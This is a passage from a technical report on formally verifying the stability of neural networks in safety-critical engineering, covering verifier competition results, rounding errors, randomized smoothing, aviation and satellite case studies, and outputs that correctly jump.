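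The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. VGG16 is by far the largest network, but some of its cases change only a single pixel. The transformers are tiny by current standards, but they are harder because they contain operations that straight lines approximate less well than they approximate ReLU. In the transformer cases, each pixel value may change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness.

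The ACAS Xu cases show the progress on small networks. The first attempts to prove them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three verifiers now solve all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per case. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then linear relaxation without branch and bound, solved about half.

None of these percentages is a success rate for networks in general. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets exclude images that CROWN can verify on its own, so the remaining cases are harder than average. Refuted cases also count as solved. On a set of traffic-sign networks, the winner solved 80 per cent of the cases, all by finding counterexamples.

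Developers can make proofs easier by training a network so that its computed limits are tight, which is called certified training, but this lowers the network's accuracy. One such CIFAR-10 network, trained for changes of up to 2/255, classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that its classification was both correct and robust for 66.0 per cent. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same design were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The competition included 60 cases from networks of this kind, and the winner solved 38. Of the 60, 36 were chosen because they had taken more than 100 seconds or had run out of time.

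Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs. The organisers deducted 15 times the value of a correct answer for each wrong one, and eight of the 13 entries lost points this way, though a missing or invalid counterexample also counted as wrong. Even the winner gave one wrong answer, on a set built with well-hidden counterexamples. Another entry, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while no other verifier reported more than 123. Ladner and colleagues do not explain this result, which deserves caution because ACT gave wrong answers on two other sets and the transformer set contains few known counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

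Vibecheck took second place, solving 3,108 cases without a penalty. A two-person team built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that users no longer have to trust the verifier's own code.

### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after nearly every operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. The result can also depend on the order of the additions, which may vary between machines and between runs.

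The effect of rounding errors on proofs depends on the size of the errors. Murray looked for false certificates from a verifier whose own calculations are exact. For three image networks, he found pairs of inputs that the verifier had certified as having the same label but that the network classified differently when run. The inputs in each pair were between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart, far too close to matter in practice. He found no false certificates for these networks at the radii researchers normally use.

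Ordinary training seems to keep rounding errors small, but proofs that assume real-number arithmetic do not check whether these errors are small. Murray altered a network's weights so that the rounding errors grew while the certificates stayed the same, and then found false certificates for ordinary test images at normal radii. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the precision or the order of operations. Every verifier they tested accepted at least one network that behaved incorrectly in some environment.

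An engineer can allow for rounding with a margin. If the computed output differs from the exact one by at most r everywhere in the region, the computed deviation is at most D(x) + 2r, and this sum has to stay below ε. The hard part is proving that r holds for every input in the region. A Lipschitz constant cannot prove this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant for the exact network and adds a separate proved limit on the rounding. On an MNIST digit classifier, this lowered the share of certified images from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent, although using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised it to 33.0. In double precision, the correction did not lower the share.

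Researchers can also verify the program instead of the mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes how they write the network in a language such as C and apply software verification tools. According to Murray, these tools still handle only small networks and solve few of the test cases.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes a different route. Instead of analysing the network, it wraps the network in a procedure whose stability follows from a theorem. For a classifier, the procedure adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and reports the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower limit on the probability of the most common label and p_B an upper limit on that of the runner-up. The reported label then stays the same for every change with a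 Euclidean norm below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

as *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) states the result. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32. When p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the distance to the decision boundary that Ford and colleagues computed for a linear classifier. For a neural network that distance was only a prediction. Smoothing turns it into a guarantee, but for the majority vote and not for the network itself.

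Smoothing doesn't depend on the network's inner workings, so it scales well. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that smoothing can certify ImageNet classifiers, which earlier methods could not handle.

A program has to estimate p_A from random samples because it cannot be computed exactly. Unlike a verifier's guarantee, the certificate therefore holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. If the estimate is right, the certificate covers every change within R, whereas probabilistic robustness tolerates a share of bad inputs. The number of samples also limits R. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the certified radius at 99.9 per cent confidence is 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies it is 3.81σ, but a system that has to answer within milliseconds may not have time for that many runs.

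Standard smoothing certifies a Euclidean ball, but limits on sensor errors usually form a box. With n inputs, the ball needs a radius of δ√n to contain a box that extends δ in each direction. That is 2δ for four inputs and about 55δ for a CIFAR-10 image. More noise can enlarge the ball, but it also obscures the input and lowers accuracy.

For regression, the smoothed output is the average of the network's outputs over the noise. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) notes that smoothing needs no retraining. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) looks for the largest radius at which the average stays within ε of its original value, which is the maximisation form of stability with ε fixed and δ unknown.

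If the network's output always lies between 0 and 1, averaging limits the slope of the output to 0.4/σ. The steep network from the discussion of EASA's formula has a slope of 10,000, and smoothing with σ = 0.01, which is 30 feet, reduces it to 40. An altitude error of 25 feet can then change the output by about 0.32 instead of 1. That still exceeds a tolerance of 0.01, and a σ large enough to meet the tolerance would spread the change over thousands of feet. Smoothing flattens the step even if the correct output has a step there.

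## What have stability checks on working systems found?

Engineers have checked the stability of networks that predict stress in aircraft parts, estimate how long bearings will last, detect faults in satellites and steer drones away from other aircraft. Most of these networks were prototypes or public test cases, not products in service, but engineers designed them for real tasks. Many of the failures came more from the choice of δ and ε or the training data than from an erratic network.

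### Predicting stress in aircraft parts

Airlines replace structural parts on schedules that assume the worst case for a whole fleet. A schedule for each aircraft would require simulating the loads it has borne, which takes too much computing to do routinely. Airbus is therefore training networks to imitate the simulation. Ducoffe and colleagues checked research prototypes that predict 81 stresses from 216 loads. Each network has two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units and about 77,000 weights.

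They allowed each load to change by up to 5 per cent. The permitted change in predicted stress, which they call the "bow tie" tolerance, depends on the prediction. In normalised, unitless values, a prediction between −10 and 10 may change by up to 1, and any other prediction by up to 5 per cent. On a graph, the permitted band has a constant width in the middle (the knot) and widens on both sides (the wings). The tolerance is fixed in the middle because 5 per cent of a prediction close to zero would allow almost no change.

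With these numbers, the tolerance drops at the edge of the knot. A prediction of 9.9 may move by 1, but a prediction of 10.1 may move by only about 0.5, and the tolerance returns to 1 only when the prediction reaches 20. Setting the tolerance to the larger of 1 and 5 per cent would remove the drop. Ducoffe and colleagues found violations mostly outside the knot.

For each of 1,000 test points, an attack tried to push each of the 81 outputs out of its band, once upwards and once downwards. CROWN and then an exact mixed-integer solver, with a limit of 300 seconds per point, checked the points that the attack did not settle. The table shows the results for a network trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and one trained for 500.

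| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 |
| Run time of the whole chain | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Run time of the exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The chain was 16 times as fast as the exact solver alone for one network and 3.4 times as fast for the other. For the 500-epoch network, the last 23 points took 307 of the 320 seconds. Longer training thus made the proofs harder without making the network more stable. The exact solver found no violations that the attack had missed, but this could not have been known without running it.

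Nearly 45 per cent of the points failed, and the requirement itself may explain part of this. Suppose a stress is the sum of +60 from one load and −40 from another, which gives 20. If the first load rises by 5 per cent and the second falls by 5 per cent, the stress becomes 63 − 38 = 25. That is a change of 5, but the tolerance at 20 is only 1, so even a perfect simulation would fail. The study doesn't establish how many failures have this cause, because a stability check compares the network's outputs only with each other. Airbus could find out by running the simulation on the inputs that the attack produced. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest looking into looser limits.

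In the later talk on Airbus's networks, Ducoffe also reported that most outputs were naturally stable but about 40 per cent caused problems. The team tried adding attacked inputs to the training data, with target values inside the permitted band. It also tried certified training on separate networks for five of the problematic outputs, which reduced the share of successful attacks by 5 to 10 per cent.

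### Estimating the remaining life of bearings

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a joint project in which the agency and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a convolutional network that estimates the remaining life of bearings in aircraft equipment. Ground maintenance staff would use the estimates. The network's inputs are condition indicators, measurements that change as a bearing wears, recorded over a window of time.

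*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) expresses two requirements for this network, stability and monotonicity, as mathematical properties. Monotonicity means that the estimated life should not rise when an indicator of damage rises. Neither property implies the other. An estimate that drops sharply when vibration passes some level can be monotone but unstable, and one that goes up and down by a few minutes as vibration increases can be stable but not monotone.

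Both properties should hold over the whole domain, but Kirov and colleagues reduced them to a representative set of local properties at the points of the test dataset. This makes the proof much easier. At a test point x, the output f(x) is a known number, so the verifier needs only one copy of the network and simple linear conditions. For stability, it looks for an x′ that satisfies

xᵢ − δᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ for every input i, and f(x′) ≥ f(x) + ε or f(x′) ≤ f(x) − ε

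If no such x′ exists, the network is stable at x. The check for local monotonicity lets an indicator rise but not fall, and searches for an x′ with f(x′) > f(x). This is weaker than monotonicity over the whole range, because the estimate could fall and then partly recover without ever exceeding f(x).

Kirov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet bounded the error this reduction introduces. Their method first uses abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval propagation, to prove what it can, then searches for counterexamples by simulation.

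EASA concluded in 2023 that formal tools needed further development before engineers could use them on machine-learning applications, especially models with many inputs. Since then, tools have improved enough to handle this network. Kirov and Rollini (2024) published the trained models, test data and properties in *Benchmark* so that others could test their verifiers on them. The annual verification competition uses three networks from this set. The 62 cases for these networks include stability and monotonicity, with input shifts of 5 to 20 per cent. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner solved all of them in July 2026.

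### Noise that enters before the network

In the Airbus and Collins cases, δ applies directly to the network's inputs, but in a satellite fault detector the noise passes through other software first. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector for reaction wheels, the motor-driven discs that turn a satellite. The system uses measurements of spin rate and friction to recognise four types of anomaly, A to D, each with three levels of urgency. Simple thresholds handle A and B. For C and D, a Python program condenses the measurements into histograms of the changes in friction, and two small networks, each with one hidden layer of ten ReLU units, classify the histograms.

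Marabou, a satisfiability solver for neural networks, can settle any such question about networks this small. But it cannot analyse the Python program, so nobody can compute exactly which histograms a noisy measurement may produce. Longuet and colleagues therefore added noise to each recording ten times and noted the lowest and highest value of each bin across the resulting histograms. These values form a box, and they used Marabou to check whether the network gives every histogram in the box the same label.

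The proof covers the box, but the box is built from a sample of ten noisy copies. If a bin's value varies continuously with the noise, the chance that an eleventh copy falls outside the range of the first ten is 2 in 11, or 18 per cent, for each bin. Longuet and colleagues report that using more than ten copies changed the box little but sharply increased the run time. They also note that the box can miss some histograms and include others that no noise would produce. So a "proved" result here is weaker than one for the Airbus network, and a counterexample may be a histogram that never occurs.

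The detector's stability depended heavily on the kind of noise. At the same signal-to-noise ratio, uniform noise did the least harm among the random noises and Poisson noise the most. Deleting up to half of the data points made little difference for most classes, but rescaling the whole signal by more than 2 per cent often changed the label. For every kind of noise except rescaling and missing data, the detector lost all stability once the noise reached about 1.8 per cent of the signal's typical strength.

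Longuet and colleagues also proved that, for three of the four labels of the anomaly C network, any histogram that meets certain conditions is guaranteed to get that label. For the highest urgency, for example, every bin has to lie within set limits, and the sum of the bin values, each multiplied by its bin number, has to lie between 2.56 and 4.29. All the correctly classified histograms of that class meet these conditions, while 11 per cent of those in the lowest urgency class fail theirs. A satellite could check such conditions in flight to identify when a label is guaranteed. The team found no such conditions for the middle urgency level or for anomaly D.

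### Larger networks

The final report of the MLEAP Consortium shows how quickly proofs become harder as networks grow. Its smallest image classifier detects craters in 32 × 32 pixel grey-scale pictures so that a space lander can avoid them. The consortium trained it on about 1,000 images from the Rosetta mission. The more precise of two methods proved that the label stays the same for 1,212 of 1,312 images when every pixel could change by 1 of 255 brightness levels, but for only 157 when every pixel could change by 2 levels.

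The consortium also modelled the effect of gamma radiation, which the lander would encounter. The radiation leaves a thin straight line on the picture, and the pixels on that line can take almost any brightness. Even when they could change by the full 255 levels, the label provably stayed the same for half of the images. It was thus easier to prove that the label stays the same under a drastic change to a few dozen pixels than under a change of 2 levels to all 1,024.

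For aircraft inspection, the consortium examined YOLOv5, a network with more than 21 million weights that draws a box around each dent or other defect in a photograph. YOLOv5 uses the smooth function SiLU, which takes a lot of computation to analyse, so the team replaced it with LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU, and retrained the network. This reduced accuracy for one type of damage. The team then let the pixels in and around each detected box change by 1 level. All 105 boxes in 48 images kept their labels, and each analysis took about 30 minutes. For larger changes, the computed limits were too loose to be useful.

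Only 61 of those 105 boxes had the correct label, and the 44 mislabeled ones were just as stable. The consortium also tested the robustness of the original SiLU network by blurring and brightening 522 pictures. Strong brightening and motion blur ruined the detection of both types of damage. The proofs and the robustness tests therefore concern two different networks, and an applicant would need both kinds of evidence for the network used in flight.

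The consortium tested systems that transcribe what air traffic controllers and pilots say. It applied a formal method to Wav2Vec, a type of speech network with 95 to 317 million weights, and called this a world first. The analysis covered a single recording, chosen for its length and difficulty, with slight noise added throughout. The words in the transcript stayed the same up to the strongest noise the hardware could handle, so the experiment didn't find the noise level that would change them.

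Ordinary tests were more informative. Two speech systems still worked fairly well when the team shortened recordings by up to about a quarter by speeding them up, but got worse beyond that. One of the systems had a word error rate of 88 to 91 per cent on undisturbed recordings of speakers with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents. The target was 10 per cent, and with so many errors it hardly matters whether the transcript is stable.

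### Collision avoidance for drones

ACAS Xu keeps other aircraft out of a safety zone around a drone. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advisory in large tables. Neural networks can replace the tables, and Cofer notes that the purpose is to save memory or computing time, since the tables already work. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically.

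The MLEAP Consortium used an exact verifier, nnenum, to check ten safety properties of these networks. Each property covers a slice of the operating domain and restricts which advisory the network may give there. Seven properties held for every network they apply to. The other three had counterexamples, 35 of them for a single property. Nnenum does not report how much of a slice is unsafe, so an engineer can't tell from the result where a backup system has to take over.

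The consortium presents these checks under LM-12, EASA's stability objective, but they don't measure how much the output changes when the input does. It argues that the objective is "almost directly satisfied" because the networks are linear, but they are only piecewise linear. Such networks can be steep, like the two-unit network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 within 0.3 feet, so whether one meets a given ε depends on the slopes of its pieces. The consortium is right that edge and corner cases need no separate tests once the whole domain is proved safe, but the ten properties cover only parts of the domain, and three of them failed.

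The MathWorks example comes closer to checking stability over the whole domain. However, every box it proved stable had the advisory "clear of conflict", so it established stability only where the network advises no maneuver.

Cofer suggests another approach for a network with so few inputs, which is to round them to values from the training data. The network then receives only inputs from a finite list, so engineers can run it on all of them. Rounding adds small jumps between neighbouring values, but engineers can find every jump by comparing neighbours in the list. Cofer expects that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even for the most critical aircraft functions, whereas networks that process images cannot yet.

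### What made proofs feasible

The table compares the checks that produced an overall count. A dash means nobody searched for counterexamples, so the undecided cases may include real failures.

| Check | Inputs that may change | Largest change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft stress, 500 epochs | All 216 | 5% of each value | 55.2% | 44.8% | 0% |
| Craters, whole image | All 1,024 | 1 of 255 levels | 92.4% | – | 7.6% |
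| Craters, whole image | All 1,024 | 2 of 255 levels | 12.0% | – | 88.0% |
| Craters, radiation line | A few dozen | 255 levels | 50.3% | – | 49.7% |
| Aircraft damage | A patch around each box | 1 of 255 levels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ACAS Xu, MathWorks example | All 5 | Anywhere in a box one twelfth of the range wide | 35.5% | – | 64.5% |

The Airbus network has far fewer weights than the damage detector and only two hidden layers, so its limits stay tight even for changes of 5 per cent. The Airbus team also used an attack and an exact solver, which left no point undecided. The consortium used only abstract interpretation on the crater images. An attack on the 1,155 images still undecided at 2 levels would have shown which are unstable and which are stable but hard to prove so.

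A δ that engineers take from the operating conditions can also be easier to handle than a general one. The radiation line, for example, limits the change to a few pixels because radiation affects a camera that way. But a limit of 1 level on every pixel has little relevance to operation unless the camera's noise stays that low.

### What the failures turned out to be

Some failures pointed to errors in the data. The MLEAP Consortium also checked a network that sorts heartbeats into five classes. For one class, moderate noise made more than two thirds of the recordings unstable. Several of the unstable recordings that the team examined had the wrong label. For example, some heartbeats lacked a wave that their label requires. Engineers could therefore use a stability check to choose which training examples an expert should recheck.

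In the crater classifier, one class was much less stable than the other. With radiation lines of any brightness, the proofs succeeded for 67.5 per cent of the images in one class and 24.6 per cent in the other, a difference that the overall figure of 50.3 per cent does not show. The consortium concluded that it had not trained the network well enough on the weaker class.

The satellite detector often confused neighbouring levels of urgency. When Longuet and colleagues counted only changes between "anomaly" and "no anomaly", measured stability was higher for every kind of noise. Most of the label changes caused by rescaling were between levels of urgency. Strong Poisson noise could still make the detector miss up to 100 per cent of the anomalies.

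Proofs can also uncover errors that a stability check would miss, since a wrong answer can be stable. Cofer describes using Marabou with two colleagues to check a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The aircraft always turned away, as intended, from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction, but it did not turn away from one coming towards it at the minimum distance.

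## When is a jump in the output the correct answer?

In some processes, a tiny change in pressure, position or age can completely change the correct output. A network that reproduces such a process correctly will fail a stability test that requires nearby inputs to have nearby outputs, but this failure does not show that the network is unstable.

The process g gives the correct output g(x) for each input x, so a perfect model would have f = g. EASA's formula compares f(x′) with f(x) and leaves g out. If g changes by ε or more between two inputs less than δ apart, the perfect model fails the requirement there, and any model that passes is wrong for at least one of the two inputs. The Airbus stress network may have failed partly for this reason, since even a perfect simulation could have exceeded the tolerance. The correct output has no jump in that case, so a smaller δ would help. A smaller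 δ would not help at a jump, because two inputs on opposite sides have very different correct outputs however close together they are.

### A valve that opens at 10 bar

Suppose a ReLU network predicts the flow through a relief valve, which opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The flow is 0 below 10 bar and 10 litres per second (L/s) at 10 bar and above. The network's output cannot jump, but it can rise steeply. Suppose its predictions are accurate to within 0.5 L/s except between 9.95 and 10.05 bar.

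At 9.95 bar its output is then at most 0.5 L/s, and at 10.05 bar it is at least 9.5 L/s. The output therefore rises by at least 9 L/s across the band:

average slope ≥ 9 / 0.1 = 90 L/s per bar

The network's output changes by at least 9 L/s across the 0.1 bar band, so its slope must be at least 90 L/s per bar somewhere in the band. If we divide the band into five steps of 0.02 bar, the output must change by at least 9/5 = 1.8 L/s over at least one of them. If the pressure sensor is accurate to 0.02 bar and the tolerance is 1 L/s, the network must exceed the tolerance, whatever its weights.

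A more accurate network does worse. In the table, the error outside the band stays at 0.5 L/s and only the width of the band changes.

| Width of the band | Steepest slope, at least | Largest change for a step of 0.02 bar, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 bar | 45 L/s per bar | 0.9 L/s |
| 0.1 bar | 90 L/s per bar | 1.8 L/s |
| 0.04 bar | 225 L/s per bar | 4.5 L/s |
| 0.02 bar | 450 L/s per bar | 9 L/s |

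Only the least accurate of these networks could meet a tolerance of 1 L/s, because any network that meets it must have an error of more than 0.5 L/s somewhere outside any band narrower than about 0.18 bar.

The conflict arises even if the model is discontinuous. For any two pressures on either side of 10 bar that are less than 0.02 bar apart, the correct flows differ by 10 L/s, but the outputs of a model that passes differ by less than 1 L/s. The model's two errors therefore add up to more than 9 L/s, so at least one exceeds 4.5 L/s. In general, a model that meets a tolerance ε at a jump of height J has an error of more than (J − ε)/2 right beside the jump.

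A random test would probably detect the jump. If the operating domain runs from 0 to 20 bar and the sensor error is equally likely to be anywhere within ±0.02 bar, the true pressure and the reading fall on different sides of 10 bar in about one trial in 2,000. A model that copies the valve perfectly has a 78 per cent chance of at least one deviation of 10 L/s in 3,000 trials.

A real valve opens over a small range of pressures, so the true function is steep but continuous. The argument still holds if that range is small compared with δ. If the flow instead rose evenly over 0.5 bar, a step of 0.02 bar would change it by only 0.4 L/s, and a model could be both accurate and stable. Whether a process counts as having a jump under a stability requirement therefore depends on δ and ε as well as on the physics.

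Sensor error is a more serious difficulty. If the pressure is 9.99 bar and the sensor reads 10.01, the model correctly returns 10 L/s for that reading, but the valve is closed and the actual flow is zero. The failed test shows that predictions based on this sensor are unreliable close to 10 bar, and a better network would not help. With a reading of 10.01 bar, the true pressure lies between 9.99 and 10.03 bar. If every value in that range is equally likely, the valve has a 75 per cent chance of being open, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 7.5 L/s, a flow that the valve never delivers. Engineers would do better to install a more accurate sensor, or a switch that reports whether the valve is open.

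### Where real processes jump

Jumps are common in physics, engineering and law.

| Process | Small change in the input | Change in the correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Shock wave | A measuring point moves from just ahead of the shock to just behind it | At Mach 2, the pressure becomes 4.5 times as high |
| Boiling | Water at atmospheric pressure passes 100 °C | The density falls from about 958 to 0.6 kg per cubic metre |
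| Buckling | The load on a shallow dome passes its limit | The dome snaps inside out |
| Contact | A falling ball reaches the floor | Its velocity reverses |
| Relay | The voltage on the coil passes the switching value | The current in the circuit goes from zero to its full value |
| Legal threshold | A person turns 18 | In most countries, the person may vote |
| Collision avoidance | The other aircraft goes from slightly above to slightly below | The better advisory changes from "descend" to "climb" |

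Some processes resemble those in the table but are continuous. For example, when the load on a straight column passes a critical value, the column starts to bend sideways. The bend grows from zero, very steeply at first but without a jump, so a small enough δ restores stability.

The correct output can also jump at the boundary between two materials. In an elliptic interface problem, for example, engineers calculate a quantity such as temperature or electric potential on both sides of such a boundary. *A Discontinuity Capturing Shallow Neural Network for Elliptic Interface Problems* (2021) describes a network designed to reproduce these jumps. The network takes one extra input, a label for which side of the boundary the point is on. Its output changes smoothly with position while the label stays the same, and jumps when the label changes.

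One of the paper's test functions is sin(2πx) for x below ½ and cos(2πx) above it, which jumps from 0 to −1 at x = ½. A network with five hidden units and 21 adjustable values, trained on 100 random points, reproduced it to within about 10⁻⁷. The largest error was near the end of the interval, not at the jump. A continuous network without the extra input would be wrong by at least 0.5, half the height of the jump, somewhere close to x = ½.

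*A categorical embedding discontinuity-capturing shallow neural network for anisotropic elliptic interface problems* (2025) extends the idea to materials that conduct better in one direction than in another. The network turns the label into a short list of learned numbers. The size of the jump at a point on the boundary is the difference between the outputs of the smooth part of the network at that point with each of the two labels. Away from the boundary the label is constant, so its derivative is zero and it adds nothing to the network's slopes. A stability check that relies on slopes, such as the CLEVER score, would miss the jump, just as it misses the jumps in Goodfellow's network with rounded inputs.

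The same design would suit the valve. The network would receive the pressure and a label, "open" or "closed", which one line of code would set by comparing the pressure with 10 bar. With the label fixed, the network would pass a stability test. The network and the comparison together would fail at 10 bar, but anyone could see why from the code. The design works only if engineers know where the jump is, and some jumps move. The position of a shock wave on a wing, for example, changes with speed and angle.

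Other jumps come from the way an answer is written down. When an aircraft turns from a heading of 359 degrees to 1 degree, it turns by 2 degrees, but the number changes by 358. An object detector's output can jump in a similar way, because the detector has to report a set of objects as an ordered list. *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets* (2023) proves that such a list must jump. Suppose a detector sorts the dents in a photograph from left to right. Dent A is near the top, and dent B is near the bottom and slightly further right, so the list is A, B. If B moves slightly left, past A, the list becomes B, A. Each entry changes by about the distance between the two dents, although the dents have hardly moved. Because dent A could be anywhere, the list jumps at uncountably many points, too many to number even in an infinite sequence.

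A different measure of output change removes these jumps. For headings, engineers can use the smaller angle between the two directions, and for a list of objects, they can match each object with its nearest counterpart before comparing positions. No choice of measure removes the valve's jump, because the flow itself changes by 10 L/s.

In collision avoidance, the correct outputs are often entries in a table. According to the MLEAP Consortium, the aim with ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones, is a network that can "completely fit the discrete input lookup tables". Such a network has to change its advisory between neighbouring entries that contain different advisories, so requiring it to stay constant there contradicts its purpose.

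### What official texts do with jumps

Under objective LM-12, EASA asks applicants to verify stability at singular points, which include jumps. The objective's formula has no exception for these points. EASA's glossary defines a singular point as one where "a given mathematical object" is undefined or stops being well behaved, for instance because it lacks a derivative, but does not specify whether the object is the process or the trained model. If it is the process, the valve has one singular point, at 10 bar. If it is the model, a ReLU network has singular points wherever a unit is at its kink. The Airbus stress network has 330 ReLU units, and almost none of their kinks would correspond to anything in the aircraft.

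EASA's objectives would contradict each other for the valve if ε were 1 L/s over the whole domain. Objective LM-10 requires tests of the trained model against its requirements, one of which would be a flow of 0 below 10 bar and 10 L/s above. No model that meets this requirement can pass LM-12 with that ε. LM-02 leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant, who could set a larger ε around 10 bar but would have to justify the exception from the process. The reason for the exception is mathematical and is not in the guidance.

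The MLEAP Consortium says its evaluation work aims to check that a model's performance is stable despite corrupted or noisy data. Under this description, a correct jump does little harm. Sensor noise makes the perfect valve model wrong in about one reading in 2,000, so its performance hardly drops. However, EASA uses the term "robustness" for steady performance.

ISO and IEC come closest to acknowledging the problem when they advise using stability requirements only where the expected behaviour has some regularity, which a process with a jump lacks at the jump. Their draft of part 3 also defines stability only for "specified" input changes, so the organisation running the test could leave out changes that cross 10 bar.

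The question may not come up soon for a real relief valve. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks in safety systems, according to a review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (2025).

### When the test wrongly demands a constant answer

An engineer who chose between models by stability alone would prefer a model that always predicts a flow of 0 L/s over a perfect copy of the valve. Training for stability can cause a similar error. Suppose the training data contain flows of 0 L/s at 9.99 bar and 10 L/s at 10.01 bar, and the training method enforces each value at all pressures within 0.02 bar of its data point. Between 9.99 and 10.01 bar, the network would then have to return both 0 and 10 L/s.

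Image classifiers face a milder version of this problem, because verifiers count any change of label within δ as a counterexample. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues point out in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025) that the new label is sometimes reasonable. In one of their examples, a small change to an image of a handwritten 0 that also resembles a 6 changes the network's answer to 6, and a person could accept either reading. They call such a counterexample a false positive.

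To estimate how many counterexamples are false positives, meaning that the new label is acceptable, researchers ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three networks for handwritten digits and three for CIFAR-10 photographs. There were thousands of images, too many to judge by eye, so they used a panel of other networks, nine for digits and 13 for photographs. They counted a label as acceptable if about 30 per cent of the panel chose it. By this test, the new label was acceptable for 190 of the 3,320 digit counterexamples (5.7 per cent) and 75 of the 2,231 photograph counterexamples (3.4 per cent).

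They then checked the panel's verdicts by hand for one network of each kind. On the digit network, the panel had accepted 48 of 695 counterexamples. People rejected 13 of these 48 and accepted 44 that the panel had rejected, so the corrected count was 79 false positives, or 11.4 per cent. On the photograph network, the corrected count was 35 of 615, or 5.7 per cent. The panel had missed more than half of the false positives on both networks, probably in part because networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

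Afzal and colleagues also relaxed the requirement so that the network could give any label that the panel accepted for the original image. On the same digit network, counterexamples fell only from 695 to 682, and proofs rose from 294 to 307. People judged 22 of the remaining counterexamples to be false positives. So for most of the 79 images with a harmless label change, the verifier also found a wrong label within the same δ.

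They conclude that the usual requirement can be so strict that verifiers cannot certify a trustworthy model. This seems to happen seldom with handwritten digits, since the verdict changed for only 13 of their 993 images. Most of the images are not close to a true boundary between classes, and most of the failures were real. The share of changed verdicts is likely to be larger for a collision-avoidance model, because boundaries between correct advisories run through its whole domain and every encounter may pass near one.

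### Rapid switching and hysteresis

An output can be correct at every moment and still cause trouble over time. Suppose the tank's pressure stays at exactly 10 bar and the model receives a reading every second, with independent noise that is as likely to be positive as negative. Each reading then has an even chance of falling on the other side of 10 bar from the one before, so the predicted flow switches between 0 and 10 L/s about 30 times a minute. A pump controlled by the prediction would start and stop at the same rate. Similarly, a pilot who gets "climb", "descend" and "climb" within three seconds is worse off than one who gets a single advisory, whichever it is, and can follow it.

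Smoothing the jump into a ramp would make the predicted flow wrong near 10 bar. A ramp could not help with an advisory, because there is no action between "climb" and "descend" for the pilot to take. The problem lies in the sequence of outputs, and EASA's formula covers only pairs of inputs.

Fink and colleagues make this distinction for control systems in general. They call a property static if it concerns only the network's output for a given input, whereas a property that depends on feedback concerns a sequence of states, as in "the advisory changes at most once in ten seconds." The methods behind most verifiers, such as interval propagation and mixed-integer programming, handle only static properties. To handle feedback, a verifier can analyze the network and the controlled system together over a fixed number of time steps, but the proof does not cover later steps. It can also search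 for a mathematical function that proves safety for all time, but such functions are hard to find for large networks. Model checking, which explores the possible states of a program, can express almost any feedback property but does not scale to large or deep networks.

The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. Relief valves have it. A valve that opens at 10 bar may close only when the pressure falls to, say, 9.3 bar. The flow still jumps, but noise can no longer make it jump back and forth. If the true pressure is constant and the error is at most δ, all readings lie within a range 2δ wide, so a gap of more than 2δ between the thresholds allows at most one switch. With δ = 0.02 bar, a gap of 0.05 bar is enough.

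This calculation assumes that opening the valve does not affect the pressure, but the valve is meant to relieve pressure. If the pressure at the valve drops by 0.3 bar as soon as it opens, a reading may fall to 0.34 bar below the opening threshold. A gap of 0.05 bar would then let the valve close at once and reopen when the pressure recovers, so the gap has to exceed 0.34 bar. Testing the network on pairs of inputs could not reveal this, because the drop depends on the tank and the pipes.

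A stability requirement on a classifier's scores is useful even where the advisory has to jump, because it lets engineers choose a hysteresis margin that stops noise from switching the advisory back and forth. With hysteresis, the software keeps the current advisory until another one's score is higher by at least a margin m. Suppose that only two advisories compete and that noise moves each score by less than ε from its value at the true input. The difference between the scores then varies by less than 4ε in total. Switching from one advisory to the other and back requires that difference to swing by at least 2m, so a margin of m = 2ε prevents it as long as the encounter itself does not change.

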